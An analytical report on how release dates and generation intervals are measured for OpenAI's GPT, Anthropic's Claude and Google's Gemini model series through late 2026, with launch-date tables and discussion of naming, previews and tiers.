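# Release Intervals Between Frontier Language Model Generations

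## What counts as a release, a generation and an interval

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems that generate text at a given time. A few companies build most of them, and each issues its models as a numbered series, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A release interval is the number of days between one model in a series and the next. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the series took seven and a half years to advance four whole numbers. The hard part of measuring an interval is deciding which day a model came out and which models to count, and these choices can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

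### From training run to product name

OpenAI trained GPT-4, for example, in two stages. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes them in outline but withholds the model's size and hardware. In the long first stage, called pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of public and licensed text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, post-training, is usually shorter and turns the base model into a product. For GPT-4, the main post-training technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

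One base model can support several products. The system card attached to the GPT-4 technical report describes the model's risks and compares two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, and had trained GPT-4-launch further to make it helpful and harmless. The two versions respond quite differently to requests for dangerous advice.

The evidence from GPT-4 suggests that pretraining, rather than post-training, makes a new generation. The base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Reasoning models complicate this. They work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI trains its own, the o-series, to do so by reinforcement learning. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of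 abstract puzzles, reports that o3 scored 53% at its medium setting on a test where ordinary step-by-step systems clustered around 30%. ARC Prize doubted that a bigger base model could easily account for the jump, but said its own explanations were speculative. If post-training alone can produce gains that large, it could also mark a new generation.

Most people identify a model's generation by its name. A whole-number release, such as GPT-4, raises the first number in the family's name, and a point release, such as GPT-3.5, falls between whole numbers. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was large. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. But the company chooses the number and doesn't have to make each step the same size.

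A higher model number also does not guarantee a more capable model. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3 together with o4-mini, a smaller model. ARC Prize found o3 the strongest public system it had tested and o4-mini the most cost-efficient. The flagship, meaning the most capable general model a developer offers at the time, was therefore o3, despite its lower number.

Measuring the interval between generations requires a stated rule for which releases count. The interval before GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, depends heavily on this rule. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) dates the point release GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026, so the interval is at most 56 days if every numbered release counts. If only whole-number releases count, the interval starts with GPT-5 in August 2025 and exceeds a year.

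### Why alignment researchers count generations

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. A safety method that works on one model may fail on a more capable one, and this is hard to know until the more capable model exists. Each generation therefore lets researchers test their methods on a stronger system, and the interval is the time they have to fix any failures before the next launch. The number of generations still to come before some worrying level of capability is the number of tests they have left.

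OpenAI has described its own releases in similar terms. When it opened GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI (2020) argued that seeing a model in real use would help it learn how to make future systems safe. Willison (2023) quotes the GPT-4 launch post, in which the company said it had spent six months aligning the model using lessons from adversarial testing and from ChatGPT, which was already public. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This was an internal measurement, and it cannot separate the effect of what OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's users from the effects of other changes between the two models. Still, it shows roughly what a useful trial would look like.

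Iacono distinguishes calendar distance, the days since a model's release, from generational distance, the number and scale of the successors that have appeared since. Two models that are both 200 days old may have had very different numbers of successors. In Iacono's audit of 40 empirical studies of AI systems, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared, and 35 of the 40 had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. He chose the studies for variety, so the figures don't describe research in general, but they do show that a finding less than a year old can already concern an earlier generation.

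### Which day a model came out

At least five events could serve as the date of a model:

- the end of training, when the system first exists
- the publication of a paper about it
- the developer's announcement
- a restricted preview, for partners or selected customers
- general availability, when anyone eligible can sign up or download it

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, and OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. The end of training is arguably the best date for measuring when a capability came into existence, but developers seldom disclose it, and OpenAI gave only the month for GPT-4.

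The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is a better test of the choice, because OpenAI spread both releases over many months. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a much smaller version of the model to the public, for fear of misuse. Under a plan it called staged release, OpenAI would publish progressively larger versions, giving people time to assess each one. Its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists the stages by number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The February version had 124 million, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI also began sharing the largest version privately with partners in May.

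OpenAI describes the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the final stage of the plan, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates its release to Tuesday 5 November. OpenAI released that version with its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model on their own machines.

With GPT-3, the paper came first. OpenAI's page for *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020) is dated 28 May 2020. On 11 June the company opened an API, a service through which outside software can send text to a model and receive its output, but only as a private beta for approved applicants. The waitlist lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly. Any of these three dates could reasonably count as the release, and each gives a different interval.

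| How the two models are dated | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement to paper | 14 February 2019 | 28 May 2020 | 469 days |
| First restricted access for outsiders | May 2019 | 11 June 2020 | 377 to 407 days |
| Full weights to private API | 5 November 2019 | 11 June 2020 | 219 days |
| Open to anyone eligible | 5 November 2019 | 18 November 2021 | 744 days |

The 219-day figure, less than half the 469-day one, deserves some suspicion because it runs from the end of GPT-2's rollout to the beginning of GPT-3's. Pairing a late date for the older model with an early date for the newer one always makes progress look faster. When both models have the same kind of date, the interval is a little over a year, or two years for open access. Even the dates in the last row are not fully comparable, since anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it, while GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's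 servers.

Reference works do not settle which date to use. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely used yearly survey of the field, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, at least a month after OpenAI published the paper. Measured from February 2019, that date would lengthen the interval to between 503 and 533 days.

Developers do not always control the release date. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. The paper also notes that staged releases have no standard length, which is a good reason not to date models by the last stage.

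### The launch-date rule

This report defines a model's launch date as the day its developer announced it and, from GPT-4 on, opened it to at least some outside users. If the announcement and the opening fall on different days, the launch date is the day of the opening.

This report dates GPT-2 and GPT-3 by their announcements, which makes the interval between them 469 days. The exception suits these models because OpenAI first presented both as research and had no established product to put them in. Dating GPT-3 from the opening of its API instead would shift its date by only 14 days. Access matters more from GPT-4 on, because a developer can demonstrate a model long before anyone else can use it.

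OpenAI unveiled a preview of o3 on 20 December 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). It released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*). Under the rule, o3's release date is 16 April 2025.

The rule counts people who may only test a model as evaluators, not users. It therefore excludes the outsiders who had some access in December. ARC Prize had tested the preview, and OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* reported that the early preview on offer was of the smaller o3-mini, with o3 to follow at an unspecified date. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) also limited participants to safety research. The rule likewise excludes the more than 50 experts who examined GPT-4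 before its launch.

A stronger reason to prefer April is that users never received the model shown in December. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different model. The December preview scored 76% on ARC Prize's first puzzle set in its low-compute configuration and 88% with the compute limits lifted. The public o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. The settings are not equivalent, and OpenAI said that the public model would not have the preview's computing budget.

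The choice greatly affects the interval between o3 and its predecessor, o1. TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 and o4 explained* dates the introduction of o1 to 12 September 2024 and its general availability to 5 December. The interval is 15 days from o1's general availability to o3's unveiling, 99 days between the two introductions, and 132 days between the two general releases. The launch-date rule gives 216 days, the longest of the four, because OpenAI let subscribers use a preview of o1 from the first day. This is arguably too generous to o1, since its preview counts as a release only because customers could use it, while they could only watch o3's.

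Some models reach selected customers before other users. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identifies the first group as members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access program. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), early access was meant to let businesses fix security weaknesses before the model spread more widely. Because these organisations were customers with work of their own to do, this report counts the limited rollout as Astra's launch and dates it 3 September 2026.

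Dating Astra by general availability would have moved its release date by only a few days, if OpenAI kept to its plan. But 525 days passed between GPT-3's private beta and the end of its waitlist. Semafor compares Astra's rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model whose capabilities had drawn scrutiny from regulators. When a restricted phase lasts for months, the launch date marks when outside use began, and most people get access much later.

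Some changes never receive a launch date. OpenAI's "chat-latest" label gives developers the current ChatGPT model, and OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind the label without giving it a new name. Iacono notes a related case at Anthropic, where requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger a safeguard may go to the older Opus 4.8. Only 7 of the 40 studies he audited reported the exact version tested. A list of launch dates includes only what developers announce, so it will undercount the changes users experience.

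## OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's GPT series began before Claude or Gemini existed, so it has the longest run of intervals. The table below applies the launch-date rule to 20 releases. It leaves out smaller versions, such as o4-mini, and updates without a new number. It lists o1 twice because subscribers could use a preview 84 days before the finished model came out.

| Model | Launch date | Days since the row above |
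|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 30 November 2022 | 916 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| o1 (finished version) | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 2 |
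| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | between 5 March and 28 May 2026 | at most 84 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | at least 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

### How firm the dates are

OpenAI's own pages give dates for most of the 2026 releases. Its *Model Release Notes*, a log of changes to the models in ChatGPT, cover GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Its list of release announcements dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, and its home page dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API the day it was announced.

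The table's date for GPT-5, 7 August 2025, comes from the name of a version listed in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI adds dates to the names of model versions in its API. These dates could record something other than a launch, but those for o3 and GPT-5.2 match the launch days that news outlets reported, including the 11 December 2025 date that TestingCatalog (2025) gave for GPT-5.2. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, the table uses the commonly reported launch days.

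GPT-5.5's launch date is known only as a range. It launched after GPT-5.4, and by 28 May 2026 OpenAI was already updating the quick-answer version, GPT-5.5 Instant. The gaps before and after GPT-5.5 add up to 113 days, whatever its exact launch date.

GPT-5.6 has two possible release dates. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview on 26 June for a small group of trusted partners, who had access through the API and Codex. OpenAI had wanted a broader release but limited the preview at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability 13 days later, on 9 July.

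The launch-date rule favours 26 June because the preview partners look more like users than like the safety researchers who tried early versions of o3. OpenAI had set prices for the model and wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still complete their normal work. The preview was also partly a test of the model's safeguards, which is a reason to treat the partners as evaluators. Counting from 26 June, the interval from GPT-5.6 to Astra is 69 days. The 56-day figure in the previous section is measured from general availability.

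GPT-6.2 appears to be OpenAI's latest flagship as of early December. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists no other OpenAI launch that month. On 1 December, OpenAI also recommended no version later than GPT-6.2 as a replacement for its retiring models.

### The gaps between whole numbers

If only whole-number releases count, the series has four intervals: 469 days from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 1,020 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 877 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 392 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The second interval was more than twice as long as the first, and the next two were each shorter than the one before. The average is about 690 days, but every interval differs from it by more than six months.

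Any claim that OpenAI has sped up therefore depends on the starting point. The latest gap is 62% shorter than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only 16% shorter than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In March 2023, the series would have suggested that generations were slowing down. The pattern is the same if GPT-3 is dated by the opening of its API, which makes the first two gaps 483 and 1,006 days.

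OpenAI released other models during the longest gap, the 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4. ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, appeared 916 days into the gap, 104 days before GPT-4. Most of the public first encountered the two models within four months of each other, which may be why GPT-4 seemed to arrive so quickly. Developers who had been using GPT-3 since its private beta had waited far longer for GPT-4.

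The length of the latest gap also depends on whether a user pays for ChatGPT. OpenAI included free users in the first rollout of GPT-5, but it released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI's release list dates the announcement of "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" to 7 October 2026, 34 days after Astra. Measured from GPT-5's launch to that date, the gap is 426 days instead of 392.

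### Point releases after GPT-5

OpenAI made six point releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The seven intervals between these releases totaled 392 days and averaged 56, but they were uneven. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.3 is hard to date because OpenAI used the number for two products. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, launched on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant, the version for everyday conversation, followed on 3 March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. The interval from 5.3 to 5.4 is therefore 28 days counting from the coding model and two days counting from the chat model.

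GPT-5.4 did not fully replace GPT-5.3 either. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, it moved existing GPT-5.1 Instant conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both versions were current at once, GPT-5.3 for quick answers and GPT-5.4 for reasoning, so not every version number can be treated as the successor of the one before.

OpenAI also changed some models without changing their version numbers. In October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress in users. It changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant in May. In January 2026, OpenAI meant to shorten GPT-5.2 Thinking's standard and light thinking times, but it also lowered the extended setting by mistake and did not restore it for a few weeks, until 4 February. Researchers who tested "GPT-5.2 Thinking" a month apart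 could therefore have tested noticeably different systems.

### The o-series, a second numbering

From September 2024 to August 2025, OpenAI released both GPT models, which answered directly, and o-series models, which reasoned first. The o-series began with o1-preview, 122 days after GPT-4o, and the finished o1 followed 84 days later. OpenAI skipped the name o2, reportedly to avoid a clash with the telecoms brand O2, so o3 was the second generation of the series.

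OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, 55 days after o3. It replaced o1-pro in ChatGPT's model menu, but OpenAI said it used the same underlying model as o3 and thought for longer. The "pro" names therefore indicate how much computation OpenAI uses for each answer, and under almost any rule o3-pro should not count as a separate generation.

The two series had different uses, and neither replaced the other. In its notes, OpenAI told o3-pro users to switch to another model, such as GPT-4o or o3, to generate images. It also described GPT-4.1 as an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for simpler coding work. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to choose between models whose version numbers could not be compared.

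GPT-5 ended this arrangement on 7 August 2025, 113 days after o3. It succeeded both GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI described it as a single auto-switching system that combined the best of its previous models. The name covered more than one model, and software called a router sent some requests to a faster model and others to one that reasoned at length. Paying users could also select GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

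OpenAI's retirement plans confirm that the two lines merged. The company set 11 December 2026 as the API shutdown date for both GPT-5 and o3, and TecAdmin's guide to the shutdown lists GPT-6.2 Sol as the recommended replacement for each.

GPT-5 was released 877 days after GPT-4. If o1-preview counts as a separate generation, that gap splits into intervals of 548 and 329 days. If o3 counts as well, the 329 days split into 216 and 113.

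| Releases that count as generations | Gaps from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, in days |
|---|---|
| Whole-number GPT releases | 877, 392 |
| The same, plus o1-preview | 548, 329, 392 |
| The same, plus o1-preview and o3 | 548, 216, 113, 392 |

Counting the reasoning models o1 and o3 as generations makes the intervals after GPT-4 shrink much faster, but the last interval then lengthens instead of shrinking. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 was more than three times as long as the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but less than half as long as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is the relevant comparison if only whole-number versions count.

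o1 introduced the training method that probably explains o3's large gains on ARC Prize's puzzles, so it seems to belong in any count of technical generations. It does not seem to belong in a count of successive products, because it did not replace the existing flagship for general use and OpenAI deliberately gave it a separate name. Counting o3 is more doubtful, since it extended o1's method.

### GPT-4.5 and the number it did not get

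GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025 as OpenAI's largest model up to then, trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Earlier whole-number releases had also brought larger models, so many observers had expected the next large model to be GPT-5. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning and that GPT-5 would combine the GPT and o-series, as it later did.

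This decision moved 161 days from one interval to another. If OpenAI had released the same models on the same days but called the February one GPT-5 and given the August one a point number, the gap after GPT-4 would have been 716 days and the gap before GPT-6 Astra would have been 553. The whole-number series would then be 469, 1,020, 716 and 553 days, a much gentler decline than the actual one, and its latest gap would be longer than its first.

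GPT-4.1 launched for developers 46 days after GPT-4.5, so the GPT-4 family's version numbers do not follow release order. It came to ChatGPT on 14 May 2025. OpenAI described it in the release notes as a specialised model that was good at coding and followed precise instructions better than GPT-4o.

OpenAI also kept the older GPT-4.5 available to paying ChatGPT users until 27 June 2026, more than four months after removing GPT-5 on 13 February.

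### Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI changed its naming system again with GPT-5.6. In the preview announcement, the company said the number would identify a model's generation and a second name would identify its tier. Sol was the flagship, Terra a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI called these "durable capability tiers" and said each could advance on its own schedule.

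The tiers' release schedules diverged almost immediately. GPT-6 began with Astra, a new tier above Sol. Nineteen days later, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*, which said the company had trained these two models with methods similar to Astra's to bring the same advances to cheaper products.

| Tier | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | – | 3 September | – | 17 November |
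| Sol | 26 June | 22 September | 29 September | 17 November |
| Terra | 26 June | – | 26 October | – |
| Luna | 26 June | 22 September | – | – |

OpenAI's release intervals differ by tier. Successive Sol versions came 88, 7 and 49 days apart. Terra had no GPT-6 version, and its next version came 122 days after the previous one. Luna has had no new version since GPT-6. OpenAI released no 6.1 version of Astra, so that tier's only interval is 75 days. If every date in the table counts as a release, OpenAI averaged one release every 19 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2.

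The tier names are also less durable than OpenAI suggested. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable model in its family and cost $5 per million input tokens. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described Sol as an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work". Comparing the two Sol models therefore means comparing a flagship with a mid-priced model. Tracking the frontier requires switching from Sol to Astra in September, which gives intervals of 69 and 75 days.

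OpenAI uses the word "generation" loosely. It called GPT-5.6 Sol "a next-generation model" in June and GPT-6 Astra "a new generation of intelligence" in September. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a "generational leap" at Astra's launch.

OpenAI's retirement policy implies an even finer division. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would generally retire models "two generations back". OpenAI applied this to GPT-5.6 after launching GPT-6.2, so it seems to treat GPT-6.2 as a generation after GPT-6. The interval between those two was 75 days, compared with 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

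The policy limits how long researchers can test a model, and the limit depends on whether they use ChatGPT or the API. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for 190 days and GPT-5.1 for 119. Models stay available longer through the API. Based on the shutdown dates in TecAdmin's guide, GPT-5 will have been available there for 491 days and GPT-5.1 for 505, long enough to compare either with several of its successors.

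## Claude and Gemini releases since 2023

Anthropic began its numbered Claude series on 14 March 2023, the same day GPT-4 launched, and Google began its Gemini series that December. Each company's latest whole-number version came 10 to 13 months after the previous one, close to the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies now also release a new model every few weeks between whole-number versions. Most of Anthropic's intermediate releases have been models at the top of its range, while most of Google's have been cheaper models.

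### Claude's launch dates

The table below covers the top of Anthropic's range. Most mid-sized and small models are listed separately in a later table.

| Model | Launch date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119 |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 237 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 124 |
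| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early April 2026 | about 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
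| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 |

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a log of changes to the Claude apps, gives the release dates for the models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, except Mythos Preview. The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a similar log for developers. For models before Opus 4.5, the table uses the commonly reported launch dates.

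The upgraded 3.5 Sonnet is a borderline entry because Anthropic did not give it a new version number. Developers could choose between the June and October versions by their dated names, so it was more than a silent update. If the upgrade is excluded, the gap between 3.5 and 3.7 is 249 days.

Claude's four intervals between whole-number releases are 119, 237, 444 and 383 days, an average of 296 days. As with OpenAI's series, whether releases have sped up depends on the starting point. The latest interval is 14% shorter than the one before it, but much longer than the second and more than three times as long as the first.

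The 383-day figure is based on Fable 5 being the first Claude 5 model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, supports this, saying that Fable 5 "introduces our 5th model generation". But the fourth generation had no Fable model to compare it with. Within a single product line, the gap was 404 days from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5 and 428 days from Opus 4 to Opus 5. The Opus line took almost as long to go from 4 to 5 as from 3 to 4.

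### Anthropic's four tiers

Storyboard18's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates* (2025) lists Opus as Anthropic's largest Claude model, Sonnet as the middle one and Haiku as the smallest. In June 2026, Anthropic added Fable, a more expensive tier above Opus. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 5.5. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic advises users to start with Opus 5.5 for most work and move up to Fable for harder problems.

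| Number | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | – |
| 4.1 | – | – | 5 August 2025 | – |
| 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| 4.6 | – | 17 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | – |
| 4.7 | – | – | 16 April 2026 | – |
| 4.8 | – | – | 28 May 2026 | – |
| 5 | – | 30 June 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| 5.1 | – | – | – | 1 September 2026 |
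| 5.2 | – | – | – | 9 November 2026 |
| 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | – |

Since Claude 4, new Opus models have come 42 to 111 days apart and new Sonnet models 90 to 141 days apart. Haiku went straight from 4.5 to 5.5, a gap of 357 days, so Haiku users waited several times longer for a new model than Opus users did.

Models with the same version number can have different release dates. Anthropic released the Claude 4.5 models over 56 days, beginning with Sonnet and ending with Opus. If Sonnet 4.5 counts as a top-of-the-range release, the 111-day interval between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 becomes two intervals of 55 and 56 days. Anthropic released the Claude 5.5 models in the opposite order, largest first, over only 15 days.

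Version numbers also don't show which model is more capable across tiers. Fable 5.2 came out 48 days after Opus 5.5 and, despite its lower number, scored higher on most of the tests Anthropic published. In the same comparison, Opus 5.5 beat the earlier Fable 5.1 on nearly every test, including FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, where it scored 45.5% against 32.4%. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but the company had little reason to favor Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.1, which is more expensive.

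Anthropic's flagship is hard to identify for those 48 days. If the flagship is always the latest Fable, the last gap in the series is the 69 days from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If it is whichever model does best on tests, that gap splits into intervals of 21 and 48 days. The flagship may also have been unclear in July. Anthropic said that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price, while DeepLearning.AI, in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, judged it better than Fable 5 at many tasks.

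On 1 October 2026, Anthropic added a "line" field to the service that lists its models, which makes it easier for software to group models by tier, such as Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. It did not add a field for the generation.

### The missing Claude 3.5 Opus

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. Haiku did, but 3.5 Opus never appeared. The Opus tier had no new version for 444 days, from 4 March 2024 to 22 May 2025.

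Customers didn't wait that long for a better model. By Anthropic's account, 3.5 Sonnet already outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic improved Sonnet twice more before Claude 4. Claude's best available model changed three times in this period, at intervals of 108 to 125 days, but someone who tracked only Opus would have seen no progress.

### Mythos Preview, a launch for selected partners

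Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in early April 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes its distribution as strictly limited, and Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps do not list it. Anyone using those notes to measure release intervals would count 70 days between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and miss the stronger model that came between them.

The table counts Mythos Preview as a launch because organisations outside Anthropic had it for about two months before its successor arrived. Almost everyone else got Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use" and called Opus 4.8 its next most capable model. The launches between April and June were therefore not in order of capability, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but were weaker.

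The restricted launch also makes the start of the fifth generation uncertain. *Behold Mythos!* treats Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 as updates to Mythos Preview. If the preview was the first model of that generation, the gap from Claude 4 falls from 383 days to about 320. However, Anthropic gave the preview no number and says that the generation began with Fable 5. A report that dates generations by name should therefore use Fable 5's release, but one that dates them by when a new level of capability first became available outside the company should probably use the preview's April release.

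Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together on 9 June, so Mythos 5 adds no separate release date. The Decoder and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) both report that the two share the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. Anthropic suspended access to both from 12 June to 1 July. It has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2, each time releasing both models together.

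Like Fable 5, Fable 5.2 passes some flagged queries to older models. In most Claude applications, cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8, which came out in May, and biology queries go to Opus 5.

### Gemini's launch dates

Google's Gemini series has fewer whole-number versions, but its release dates are harder to determine because Google usually offers a model as an "experimental" or "preview" version before calling it stable. Customers can use these early versions, so the table uses the release date of each model's first one.

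| Model | Launch date | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
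| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 6 |

The dates from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.8 Flash come from Google's developer changelog (Google, 2026). TechTarget's *Google starts incorporating Gemini across AI software stack* reports that Google introduced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google added Pro to its chatbot Bard that day and gave developers access to the model a week later. The date for 1.5 Pro is the commonly reported start of a limited preview, 54 days before the changelog first lists the model on 9 April 2024.

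The gaps between Gemini's whole-number versions are 371, 342 and 316 days. Of the three companies' series, this is the most even and the only one in which every gap is shorter than the one before. Google uses the whole number to name a family, at least for the second generation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, groups the 2.0 and 2.5 models as the "Gemini 2.X model family".

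The steady decline depends on counting 2.0 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper tier, as the start of Gemini 2. The first Gemini 2.0 Pro came out 56 days later, on 5 February 2025, and only as an experimental version. Dating the second generation from that model gives gaps of 427, 286 and 316 days, so the latest gap is longer than the one before it.

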